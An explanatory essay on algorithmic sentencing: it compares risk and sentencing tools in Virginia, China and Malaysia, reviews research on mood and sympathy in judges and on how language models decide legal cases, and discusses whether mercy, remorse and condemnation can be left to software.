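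Virginia's judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines. Ticking the box to recommend diversion added it to the permitted outcomes but left the ordinary range open, so a judge could ignore the recommendation and sentence within that range without giving reasons. Judges stayed within the guidelines in about 80% of all cases but followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert. The need for written reasons may explain part of the difference, though a range is also easier to comply with than a single recommendation.

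Stevenson and Doleac tested the box's influence by comparing defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups were otherwise alike. Those who narrowly qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The 44% figure therefore probably overstates the tool's influence on people near the cutoff, because judges would have diverted many of them anyway. Judges diverted 16% of defendants whose box was not ticked.

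The researchers measured the tool's overall effect by taking the change among eligible defendants after July 2002 and subtracting the change among offenders the tool did not cover. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that, by this measure, incarceration rose by about one percentage point, from 79%, and new felony convictions within three years rose by about 0.8 points, from 19%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

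The averages do not show a change in who went to prison. If judges had been diverting 15 of 50 low-risk thieves and 15 of 50 high-risk ones, and then changed to 20 and 10, the total diverted would still have been 30. Actual sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher, although the state had designed the tool only to make sentences more lenient.

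### Youth and race in Virginia

Burglary was not an eligible offence, so suppose A and B had been convicted of theft instead. Being under 30 would have added 13 points to A's score, while five or more earlier terms in adult jail or prison would have added only nine. Judges often did not follow this weighting of age. Among defendants with the same score and guideline recommendation, they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23.

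The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by about 12%, relative to older defendants. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges following every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 15 points, so judicial discretion spared them most of that increase.

The evidence on race is less clear. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline recommendation, mainly because of differences in previous incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Yet the study found no statewide change in the racial gap in sentences, though it could not rule out a 12% relative increase for Black defendants. One reason for the lack of change may be that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly without the tool.

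In the courts where the cutoff made the most difference, Black defendants' sentences lengthened by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Their higher scores caused only part of this change, because judges were also about three percentage points more likely to divert a white defendant with a high score than a Black defendant with one. Discretion therefore helped young defendants and hurt Black defendants under the same tool and override rule. These courts may differ from others in ways besides their use of the tool, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

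A tool can also narrow racial gaps. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that racial gaps in pretrial detention shrank as judges followed the recommendations more often. The report concludes that if the judges who rarely followed them did so more often, more people could go free with no effect on public safety. Pretrial detention has a narrower purpose than sentencing, so judges had fewer reasons of principle to depart from the recommendations.

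### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac considered whether Virginia's tool simply forecast badly. They measured its accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This was 57.9% for the tool and 59.1% for a machine-learning model that they built with much more information, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both could separate groups with higher and lower rates of reoffending, but neither was much use for predicting what any one person would do. The offenders were more alike than those in most such studies, which makes prediction harder.

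The researchers also tested whether prison caused enough later crime to cancel its benefits. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. Prison therefore seems to have reduced reoffending among people near the cutoff, an effect that much of the research on custody has not found. They could not test this for people with the highest scores.

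Judges who regard youth as a reason for mercy will give up most of the reduction in rearrests that the scores make possible. Suppose a court has 100 thieves and 50 prison places. Half the thieves are 20-year-olds like A, with a 50% chance of rearrest if free, and half are 45-year-olds like B, with a 20% chance. If judges ignore the scores and imprison 25 of each, they can expect 17.5 rearrests among those they release. If they follow the scores and imprison everyone like A, they can expect ten. The whole reduction of 7.5 rearrests comes from imprisoning 20-year-olds in place of 45-year-olds.

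Judges used the tool less over time, diverting 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% later. In one survey, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, reports that some judges had no training in the tool and others had no diversion programmes to send people to. Judges without programmes could not divert defendants even if they accepted the forecast.

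In 2001, Virginia introduced a different tool for sex offenders. It could only raise the top of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall. Many judges had mentioned in interviews that they risk blame when someone they release reoffends, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected them from it. If this explanation is right, the tool gave judges more room to be lenient by reducing a political risk that had constrained them.

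### Sentencing software in China

Courts and prosecutors' offices across China are building their own platforms instead of using a single sentencing program, according to Guo and Yang's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (2025). The best known is Shanghai's "206" system, which the city's High People's Court developed with the technology company iFlyTek. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, the project began with automated checks that the police had submitted all the required evidence. The system also learns from past cases to recommend sentences to prosecutors and judges. In a simpler kind of program, the judge selects factors, such as a drunk driver's blood alcohol level, and sees the average sentence in similar cases.

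Judges and prosecutors may reject these suggestions. But according to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Court has required judges since 2020 to look for earlier cases with similar facts and legal issues, and decide whether to refer to them. Nobody has settled how to tell whether two cases are similar. If a search for cases like B's returns only those of burglars with long records, 24 months will look lenient by comparison. Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that internal court authorities often define what counts as similar.

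Court management and software may put more pressure on Chinese judges to conform than the law does. A strong doctrine of precedent is not the main source of this pressure. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025), which analysed more than 10,000 judgments, disputes the common view that even the Supreme People's Court's official "Guiding Cases" bind other courts in practice.

A platform in Jiangsu province compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if a "deviance ratio" passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the ratio is the difference between the two sentences divided by the prediction, and the threshold is 20%. If the program predicts 24 months and the judge drafts a sentence of 18, the ratio is 25% and the warning appears. A fixed percentage leaves judges the least room in minor cases. Taking one month off a predicted four-month sentence would trigger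 the warning, while a judge could take almost two years off a predicted ten-year sentence without triggering it.

Luo found that judges who deviate from the recommendation must first justify doing so to their court's leadership. Written reasons may improve a judgment when they are addressed to the parties, who can answer them on appeal, but having to explain a deviation privately to a superior is more likely to discourage judges from deviating. One provincial high court described the change as moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". In Jiangsu, where a platform drafts whole judgments, some judges called the result "multiple-choice justice".

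It is unclear how widespread these practices are. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Stephen Chen reported the Supreme People's Court's claim that AI has a role in every verdict. But the Blavatnik School of Government notes that courts are not all equally equipped, and that role could be as minor as transcribing a hearing.

### The Shanghai figures

Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* summarises research based on data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases that prosecutors handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

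Prosecutors may have used the system mostly for easier cases, and Wu and Lin's summary does not describe how they chose. This could matter a great deal. Suppose the system has no effect at all. Judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, and complex cases take twice as long. If 86% of the AI cases are simple and only 52% of the others are, then judges will accept

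0.86 × 80 + 0.14 × 50 = 75.8%

of the recommendations in the AI cases and

0.52 × 80 + 0.48 × 50 = 65.6%

in the others. The AI cases will also take 23% less time on average. The two groups would have to differ a lot for this to explain both results completely, but a smaller difference could still explain part of them. Prosecutors could settle the matter by assigning the system to cases at random, or at least by comparing cases of the same offence and difficulty.

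Even if the system raised the acceptance rate, it may not have improved the sentences. The 206 system makes recommendations to both judges and prosecutors, who will agree more often if they start from the same prediction, even if it is a poor one. Judges still did not accept a quarter of the AI-supported recommendations, so they were not simply deferring to the system.

Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that the system has more influence at an earlier stage. They found that prosecutors who see its recommendation first have great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts might justify a different sentence. They describe this as an anchoring effect but do not quantify it. Its size cannot be calculated from the acceptance rates, because those compare prosecutors' recommendations with judges' decisions.

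Prosecutors can also show the prediction to the defendant. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant admits guilt in return for leniency. A prosecutor might say that the system predicts three to five years and that a guilty plea will result in three. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that prosecutors are using it, so they cannot check whether three years is a concession. Once the defendant has agreed, nobody in the courtroom has much reason to argue for a shorter sentence.

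Wu and Lin also warn that officials who follow the recommendation can blame the system or its developers for a bad sentence. A prosecutor who departs from it takes sole responsibility for the result, so following it is safer even for a prosecutor who thinks it is wrong.

### Malaysia's sentencing tool

A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian state of Sabah, first used an AI sentencing system in February 2020. The state-owned company Sarawak Information Systems had developed it with the judiciary. Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* reports that the pilot in Sabah and Sarawak covered drug possession and rape, and that courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool for 20 types of crime in mid-2021.

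The company trained the system on cases from 2014 to 2019, so it has the weaknesses of any system that learns from past sentences. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, considered this dataset somewhat limited. The developers removed race from the variables, but according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), the version for Peninsular Malaysia takes the offender's nationality, occupation and marital status as inputs. Any of these could partly stand in for race if it differs between ethnic groups. The recommended ranges come from cases in Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur sees what courts on Borneo have usually done.

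The Khazanah Research Institute found that judges in the pilot followed the recommendation in about a third of the cases it studied. Some gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the suggested sentence was too weak a deterrent. This low rate suggests that judges felt free to disagree, but it does not rule out anchoring. A judge who raises a suggested 10 months to 12 may have intended to give 18 before seeing the recommendation.

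In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the defendant had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The system recommended 10 months in prison, but the magistrate gave 12 to send a message to other offenders. The High Court then reduced the sentence, which the Blavatnik School of Government counts as a second departure from the recommendation. The High Court didn't explain its decision, so the case gives lower courts no guidance on how much weight to give a recommendation. In another case, a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur imposed a fine of 1,800 ringgit for causing hurt, when the system had recommended between 800 and 1,000.

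In a 2025 appeal from Sandakan, also in Sabah, the High Court upheld a ten-month sentence that matched the system's recommendation. The system had recommended the same sentence in *Denis*, although this defendant had 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, seven times as much. Other facts, such as earlier convictions, may explain that. The defendant argued that the recommended sentence was excessive, and the court replied that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. Courts ordinarily review a magistrate's reasoning this way, but such a review doesn't test whether the system's figure was sound.

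As of July 2026, Malaysia had no rules specifically about AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges who use it. The government expected to introduce a general AI bill later that year. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes the rollout in Peninsular Malaysia as gradual and announces a study of what judges and magistrates there think of the tool. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, told Reuters that "the AI acts like a senior judge". He fears that young magistrates will accept its advice without question and that many defence lawyers will not appeal.

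### Comparing the three systems

| | Virginia | China | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool gives | A recommendation to divert, or none | A predicted sentence | A suggested sentence or range |
| Formal cost of departing | None | Reasons to court leadership where alerts operate | No rule specific to AI |
| Recorded agreement | 44% of recommendations to divert | 75.8% of AI-supported recommendations in Shanghai | About a third of pilot cases |

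Judges agree with recommendations most often where departing from them is most burdensome, but the percentages measure different things. Virginia's judges answered a yes-or-no question. The Shanghai figure counts prosecutors' recommendations, and judges accepted most of those without AI too. In Malaysia, judges could depart from the recommendation by a single month. None of the three studies recorded what judges intended to do before they saw the recommendation, so none can measure anchoring.

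An advisory tool removes discretion in practice when judges who have good reasons for another sentence usually give the recommended one anyway. This is most likely if they see the recommendation before forming a view, cannot tell how the program reached it, and must answer to a superior for departing from it. China's deviation alerts come closest to this. If judges' final sentences almost always matched the program's, even when their first view had been very different, the system would in effect be automated sentencing. A rule requiring a human to make the final decision would not prevent this, because judges would still comply with it by signing every sentence.

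Whether departures defeat the tool depends on its purpose. If it is meant to make sentences consistent, it can make them less so when half the judges use it and the rest ignore it. Two judges who would both have jailed a low-risk thief may now give different sentences because only one trusts the score. If the tool is meant to reduce crime, departures do no harm when judges know something relevant that the program does not. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of such knowledge in Virginia by testing whether their own risk forecast could explain the departures. It could not, but their forecast also came from written records, so it could not have detected anything a judge learned by watching a defendant in court.

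Virginia's tool ranked people by their chance of reconviction, but judges also considered how much a 20-year-old was to blame. If the legislature agreed with the judges about youth, it could have built that into the tool, for example with a more generous cutoff for people under 23, and accepted that the tool would prevent less crime. If it disagreed, it needed to make it harder for judges to depart from the tool's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a risk assessment tool can deliver reform without a meaningful penalty for ignoring it. But a penalty strong enough to make judges follow the legislature's policy could also deter them from correcting the tool's mistakes.

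Legislators could reduce this conflict by making departures harder in only one direction. Virginia wanted to incarcerate fewer nonviolent offenders. In one simulation in the *Online Appendix*, giving every low-risk defendant a sentence without custody cut incarceration by about 19 percentage points, though simulations with other assumptions showed smaller cuts or none. The state could have required judges to give written reasons for jailing anyone the tool recommended for diversion, while leaving them free to divert anyone else. A judge could still have shown mercy to A, whatever his score, but would have had to explain jailing a low-risk thief like B.

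## Emotion and mercy in sentencing

A judge who gives a young burglar a lighter sentence than a program recommends may do so partly because of how she feels about him. In the 19th century, many people assumed that well-trained judges with the same facts and laws would always reach the same verdict, according to Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*. Judicial oaths still require judges to set aside their feelings about the parties (Rachlinski, 2015, *Heart Versus Head*). A program has no such feelings, which some people consider its main advantage over a judge and others its main defect. The two groups often have different emotions in mind.

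### Moods, feelings and mercy

A judge's passing mood has nothing to do with the case. If a bad night's sleep leads a judge to give burglar B 27 months instead of 24, nobody would defend the extra three months.

A judge's anger at the offender comes from the case. It may help her notice that a burglar who also tore up a widow's photographs did something worse than theft, but it may also lead her to add months to a sentence because an offender was rude to her in court.

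Sympathy is feeling for the victim or the offender. It can arise from facts that matter to the sentence, such as the offender's abusive childhood, or from facts that don't, such as good looks.

A judge assessing remorse forms a belief about whether the offender is sorry. That belief is true or false, even if she bases it on her emotional reaction to him.

Mercy is a decision to be more lenient than the offender deserves. People often confuse it with equity, which means correcting a general rule that fits a case badly. Suppose the rules add four months to B's sentence for burglary at night, but he broke into an empty holiday house. A judge who gives him 20 months instead of 24 is using equity, since he deserved only 20. If B did deserve 24 months and she gave him 18 because he was dying, she would be showing mercy. A program that minimised the distance from the deserved sentence would treat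 the equitable sentence as correct and the merciful one as a six-month error.

### Rulings after lunch and after football

The best-known evidence on mood comes from a 2011 study in which Shai Danziger and two colleagues analysed more than 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole boards. According to the summary in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a prisoner's chance of a favourable ruling was about 65% just after a food break, fell to nearly zero by the next break, and then returned to about 65%. If hunger or tiredness caused the whole change, the time of the hearing would matter more than almost anything the prisoner had done.

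Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. If a board granted 40% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 10% from those without, its rate would fall from 40% to 10% in every session even if hunger had no effect on its decisions. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they adjusted for legal representation.

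Andreas Glöckner then used simulations to show that time management could explain part of the drop. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will issue more of the quick refusals at the end of the session. The psychologist Daniël Lakens thought the effect was too large to be psychological, because everyone who worked in the courts would have noticed it. The study shows that favourable rulings varied with the timetable, but mood may account for little of the pattern.

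Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan isolated the effect of mood better by using football results, which do not change which cases a court hears. They found that juvenile courts in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's team lost a game it was expected to win. Neither unexpected wins nor losses in games expected to be close had an effect. The increase came from judges who had earned their undergraduate degrees at the university. McKinney reports in *How to hack a judge’s brain with science* that the children who received longer sentences were Black and aged 10 to 17.

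A good college team suffers only a few such defeats in a season, so they could affect only children whose hearings fell in those weeks. But if a defeat made judges harsher mainly towards Black children, the bad mood probably brought out a bias they already had.

Liu cites research on mood which found that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. The effect disappeared when the legal scholar Holger Spamann later corrected errors in that research and added more years of data.

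Automated sentencing would remove whatever influence a judge's mood has, but courts have less drastic remedies. New American judges already learn to watch for hunger and tiredness, as the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton explains in *Cyber-U* (Norton and Rapoport). A judge could also write down a sentence and review it the next day. Liu suggests that AI could prompt judges to reconsider decisions that depart from the usual pattern, although China's deviation alerts show how such prompts can become pressure to conform.

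### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

Sympathy is harder than mood to study in real cases, because likeable defendants may also differ from others in ways that legitimately affect the result. Oxera's *Behavioural biases in the judiciary* (2020) contrasts studies of real rulings with laboratory studies, in which researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave each of 32 U.S. federal judges one of four versions of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The versions differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether precedent supported the ruling under appeal. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges spent 55 minutes on the case.

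The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. The rates at which judges upheld the ruling against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. If this means percentage points, and half the judges saw each defendant, the gap is about seven judges out of 16. The difference is large, but the experiment was small. The precedent was also weak, and a stronger one might have influenced the judges more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

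*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed the precedent and not their sympathies, the opposite of the result for judges. The students also looked at the documents in a different pattern and gave different written reasons.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then ran the experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy did not, which was similar to the students' pattern and the opposite of the judges'. According to a news report (Mousicos, 2025, *Study*), GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases.

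Posner and Saran also tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They told it about legal realism, the theory that judges respond to more than legal rules. They also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post that they had Claude draft from their paper and then edited, says that none of this worked, and that the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

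### GPT-5 and the choice-of-law problem

Their second experiment used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had already given to 61 federal judges, with 50 minutes to decide it. Each judge had to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim (a choice-of-law problem). Some judges had to apply a firm rule, and others a looser standard that left more to their judgement. Klerman and Spamann also varied which side deserved sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

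In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5. They report that it reached the legally correct result in 100% of trials, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. About 32 of the 61 judges chose correctly, which is no better than chance. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 65%. The judges were also working without the law clerks who would normally research a point like this for them.

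GPT-5's perfect score comes from repeated runs on a few versions of one problem. It shows that the model can solve that problem reliably, which a court would want to know, but not that the model would succeed in many different cases.

### Why Posner and Saran do not prefer the machine

Posner and Saran do not conclude from these results that the models are better judges. Like the earlier study, they call any departure from the law an error, but they accept that a judge applying a loose standard may be using the discretion it gives her. They think this apparent weakness in human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would "produce bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint" (quoted by Norton and Rapoport).

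They also argue that GPT-4o is probably worse than experienced judges, because it decided the appeal much as the law students did, and experienced judges are better at judging than students are. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

This argument is weaker than it looks because judges may be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's likeability. Similarly, experienced drivers are safer than learners but may check their mirrors less often.

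The idea that judges depart from the law wisely also fits the accident case badly. Judges who were bending the law to reach kinder results should have done so more often for the sympathetic side. Klerman and Spamann found no sign of that, though a study of 61 judges could have missed a small effect. Some of the departures were probably ordinary mistakes, and the University of Chicago Law School reports that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

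Posner's lecture offered a different explanation for the models' behaviour. They learn law from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of how judges decide. That story can be incomplete, as in the war-crimes appeal, where the judges' reasons left out the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. A model trained on such reasons would learn that sympathy plays no part in judging.

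Neither experiment involved sentencing, and the results do not easily apply to it. A defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether his conviction was lawful, so a judge who lets it affect an appeal is making a mistake. At sentencing, however, U.S. federal law requires the court to consider the defendant's "history and characteristics". A judge who followed that law strictly would have to consider some of the facts that make people sympathetic.

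In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how models handle conflicts between a legal rule and justice in a particular case. They ran six experiments with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, producing about 50,000 decisions, and compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, in contrast to Posner and Saran's experience with GPT-4o, but they remained far more rigid than people.

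This could be a serious problem under the English sentencing guidelines, which allow an exception in the interests of justice. A model that can consider the rule or the exception, but can't weigh them against each other, can't apply the guidelines properly. It would probably sentence the burglar of the empty holiday house as if he had broken in on a sleeping family.

### Irrelevant influences on language models

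Irrelevant features of a case can change a language model's answers. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the evidence has this effect. It used six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with one passage pointing to guilt and one to innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 runs. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had done the same task in an earlier study.

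Both models and the human participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. In half the runs, Bessis and colleagues also asked for an interim rating after the first passage. The table shows how many points higher the final rating was when the incriminating passage came last.

| | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.8 | 1.8 |
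| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to the order of evidence as people were. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive, which suggests that newer models may be less prone to order effects. Giving an interim rating also made GPT-4o's final rating harsher in both orders, a bias that people did not share. The difference was 0.7 points when the evidence of innocence came last and 1.3 points when the evidence of guilt did.

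Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about 0.3 points but did not eliminate it. Telling it to act as a legal expert or be ready to justify its answer made no reliable difference. The task was about guilt, so the results do not show how many months the order of evidence would add to a sentence. In English sentencing hearings, the prosecution normally describes the offence first and the defence speaks in mitigation afterwards. If the effect carries over to sentencing, a model that read the mitigation first would tend to be harsher.

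Liu's own experiments concern sympathy for victims. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it undamaged or breaks it. The damage reveals nothing about the student's character, but all five models rated her as more moral when the classmate broke the iPad. The difference ranged from 0.5 points on a nine-point scale for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an earlier study, people raised their rating by about 0.5.

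Another story involved a sexual assault. People tend to think less well of a victim who had at first consented to intimacy, but Liu found no such penalty in the models. However, only two models answered both versions of the story, and both gave the victim the highest possible rating each time, which could have hidden a small penalty. The experiment was also small, with at most ten valid answers per model for each version. It measured ratings of the victim, not sentence length, although a model that rates a victim more highly might also treat the offence as more serious.

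The models' answers also varied a great deal between runs. When Liu asked how likely they were to impose a death sentence, ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. Although a model has no moods, this variation would be no less arbitrary for the person being sentenced than a judge's severity changing with her mood.

### Whether mercy can be written down

If an advanced program could be made steady enough, it might still seem to lack something valuable, because it could not decide to be merciful. Thomsen thinks designers can include any fact that the correct theory of sentencing makes relevant. Applied to mercy, the argument runs as follows:

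1. When a judge shows mercy, either she has a good reason or she does not.
2. If she has a good reason, it applies to every offender in the same position, and designers can write it into the program.
3. If she does not, she is treating offenders differently for no good reason, which is arbitrary.
4. So a program could keep everything worth having in mercy.

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy posed a similar dilemma in the 1980s. He argued that a judge's mercy is either part of justice, and so not a separate virtue, or a departure from justice that she has no right to make.

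One reply to step 3 is that mercy is a gift. A lender who forgives one debt does no wrong to her other debtors, even if she cannot say why she chose that one. But a lender gives up her own money, whereas a judge acts for the public and has a duty to treat offenders alike. A machine could give such gifts by halving one sentence in every 20 at random. Hardly anyone would want that, which suggests that people who value mercy expect it to rest on reasons.

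Step 2 is more vulnerable. A reason can apply to everyone in the same position even if nobody thought of it beforehand. A judge who is lenient to the father whom kidnappers forced into burglary can explain why in her judgment, which gives later courts a reason to treat similar fathers the same way. Her decision is not arbitrary, even though we could not have relied on any designer to foresee the father's case. Programmers could add the rule afterwards, but the father would already have served his sentence.

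This supports giving someone the power to recognise new reasons for mercy, but not leaving familiar acts of mercy to each judge's feelings. In Virginia, judges' discretion helped young defendants, but in some courts it hurt Black defendants. Offenders who are surly, inarticulate or unlike the judge may most need the protection of a rule.

### A defendant who is dying

Suppose B deserves 24 months and his doctors expect him to live for one year. He is no less to blame than a healthy burglar. But a 24-month sentence would take all of his remaining life, compared with about a fifteenth for a man with 30 years left.

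Some people would say that B deserves fewer months because the same term punishes him more severely. They would call a shorter sentence equity. Others would say that he deserves the full 24 months but that the court should let him die at home out of compassion, which is mercy. The program needs his medical prognosis in either case.

The designers must also decide how much mercy the program should show. They could have it minimise

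*(s − 24)² + k × s*

where *s* is the sentence in months and *k* is the weight on sparing a dying man each month in prison. The lowest point is at *s = 24 − k ÷ 2*, so a *k* of 12 gives him 18 months and a *k* of 48 lets him go home. If the designers instead use the plain distance between *s* and 24, he serves the full 24 months for any *k* below 1 and nothing for any *k* above 1. A program built that way could never take just a few months off.

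A cut-off would be worse. If the rule spares anyone with less than 12 months to live, a man expected to live 13 months goes to prison while one expected to live 11 does not, although no doctor can predict death that precisely. A sliding scale would avoid the jump, but it would still depend on uncertain medical estimates and would give defendants a reason to look for a pessimistic doctor.

Legal systems differ on whether leniency for serious medical conditions should follow a rule. In *R v Bernard*, reported in 1997, the English Court of Appeal treated such leniency as an act of mercy in exceptional cases, not as a general principle. American federal courts can release a prisoner early for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", and the Sentencing Commission lists terminal illness as one of them.

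The case for a rule is strong here because terminal illness is familiar, doctors can document it, and the reason for leniency applies equally to unpleasant and charming people. A judge should still be able to depart from the rule, for example if B wants to go home to a wife he has beaten.

### Remorse that appears only at the hearing

Suppose A's file contains a guilty plea and nothing to suggest that he is sorry. At the hearing, the householder describes how her children have been afraid to sleep since the burglary. A, who had barely spoken to his lawyer or probation officer, breaks down and apologises to her. A program working from the file would give him the 18 months he deserves, but a judge who saw this might give him 15.

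English courts treat remorse as a mitigating factor. Some retributivists would object that A's later feelings cannot change how much he was to blame on the night of the burglary. If they are right, taking three months off his sentence is mercy. If remorse does reduce what he deserves, 15 months is the just sentence, and the program was wrong because its information was incomplete.

In either case, A's behaviour is a reason to hold a hearing before anyone sets the sentence, but it does not show that the judge should choose the number of months. She could enter "genuine remorse" and let the program subtract three months. But it is unclear whether she or anyone else can tell if the remorse is genuine.

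The legal scholar Susan Bandes has found no evidence that people can evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom, and some evidence that race affects their judgements. In a hypothetical group of 100 burglars, 40 are truly sorry. A judge recognises 60% of those 40, and 40% of the other 60 fool her. She therefore reduces the sentences of 24 burglars who are sorry and 24 who are not, and misses 16 who are sorry. She makes 40 mistakes, as many as if she had ignored remorse and reduced nobody's sentence.

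The two policies are equally good only if both kinds of mistake matter equally. If remorse reduces what people deserve, sentencing by her impressions leaves 16 men with sentences that are too long, compared with 40 if she ignores remorse. Giving everyone the reduction would leave no one with too long a sentence, but 60 men would get a reduction they had not earned. A court that cares mostly about avoiding excessive punishment should therefore consider shorter sentences for all burglars before relying on reading their faces.

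A model that analysed video of the hearing might not do better. Nobody has recordings with reliable labels for who was truly sorry, so designers would probably train it on judges' impressions. It would then learn which defendants look remorseful to judges, and with that any effect of race on those impressions.

An offender's conduct is better evidence of remorse than his tears. If A repaired the householder's door, returned her property and kept away from his old friends, a court could record those facts and a program could use them. But an offender whose remorse began at the hearing has had no time to do any of this. English courts can defer sentence for some months to see how an offender behaves, which would give A a chance to show that his remorse was sincere.

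## Condemnation, reasons and the right to a human judge

Suppose designers solved all these problems and built a program that always gave the right sentence, allowing for remorse and everything else that matters. Burglar B would get 24 months from either the program or a good judge. Some people would still want the judge. They may think that only a person can condemn an offender, that B should get reasons he can dispute, or that he has a right to have a human being decide his case.

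### The argument from condemnation

Judge Judy, who decides each sentence herself, and Judge Joe, who always follows an equally good program, come from Isaac Taylor's *Justice by Algorithm*. His argument that Joe's courtroom lacks something has these steps:

1. It is valuable for a court to condemn what the offender did when it sentences him, and to show how wrong it was.
2. A sentence condemns only if someone is its author, meaning that he or she settled on it and can answer for it.
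3. That person must have the standing to speak for the community.
4. Joe is the author of the decision to follow the program, but not of any of the sentences.
5. So Joe's sentences do not condemn anyone.

The first and third steps are mainly about victims. A court that condemns B shows the householder that her community takes her rights seriously. Her neighbours may condemn him too, but they speak only for themselves. Taylor thinks people can accept this even if they believe that only crime prevention justifies prison, because condemning someone in a courtroom does far less harm than locking him up.

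The second and fourth steps rely on a distinction between two kinds of responsibility. If Joe knowingly used an unreliable program, we could blame him for the injustice that followed. But if the program had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values. We could sensibly ask him why he trusted the program, but not why B got 24 months instead of 20.

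Taylor leaves room for software in sentencing, provided it is under what he calls "meaningful public control". He adapts the idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people want "meaningful human control" and some think the designers could exercise it. Officials who wrote a sentencing program for a public agency would know which offenders it punished more, and could defend that choice. A private company could meet the requirement only if public bodies closely controlled what it built. A program that learned its own weights from data might fail even if a public agency had built it, because no official would have chosen the weights.

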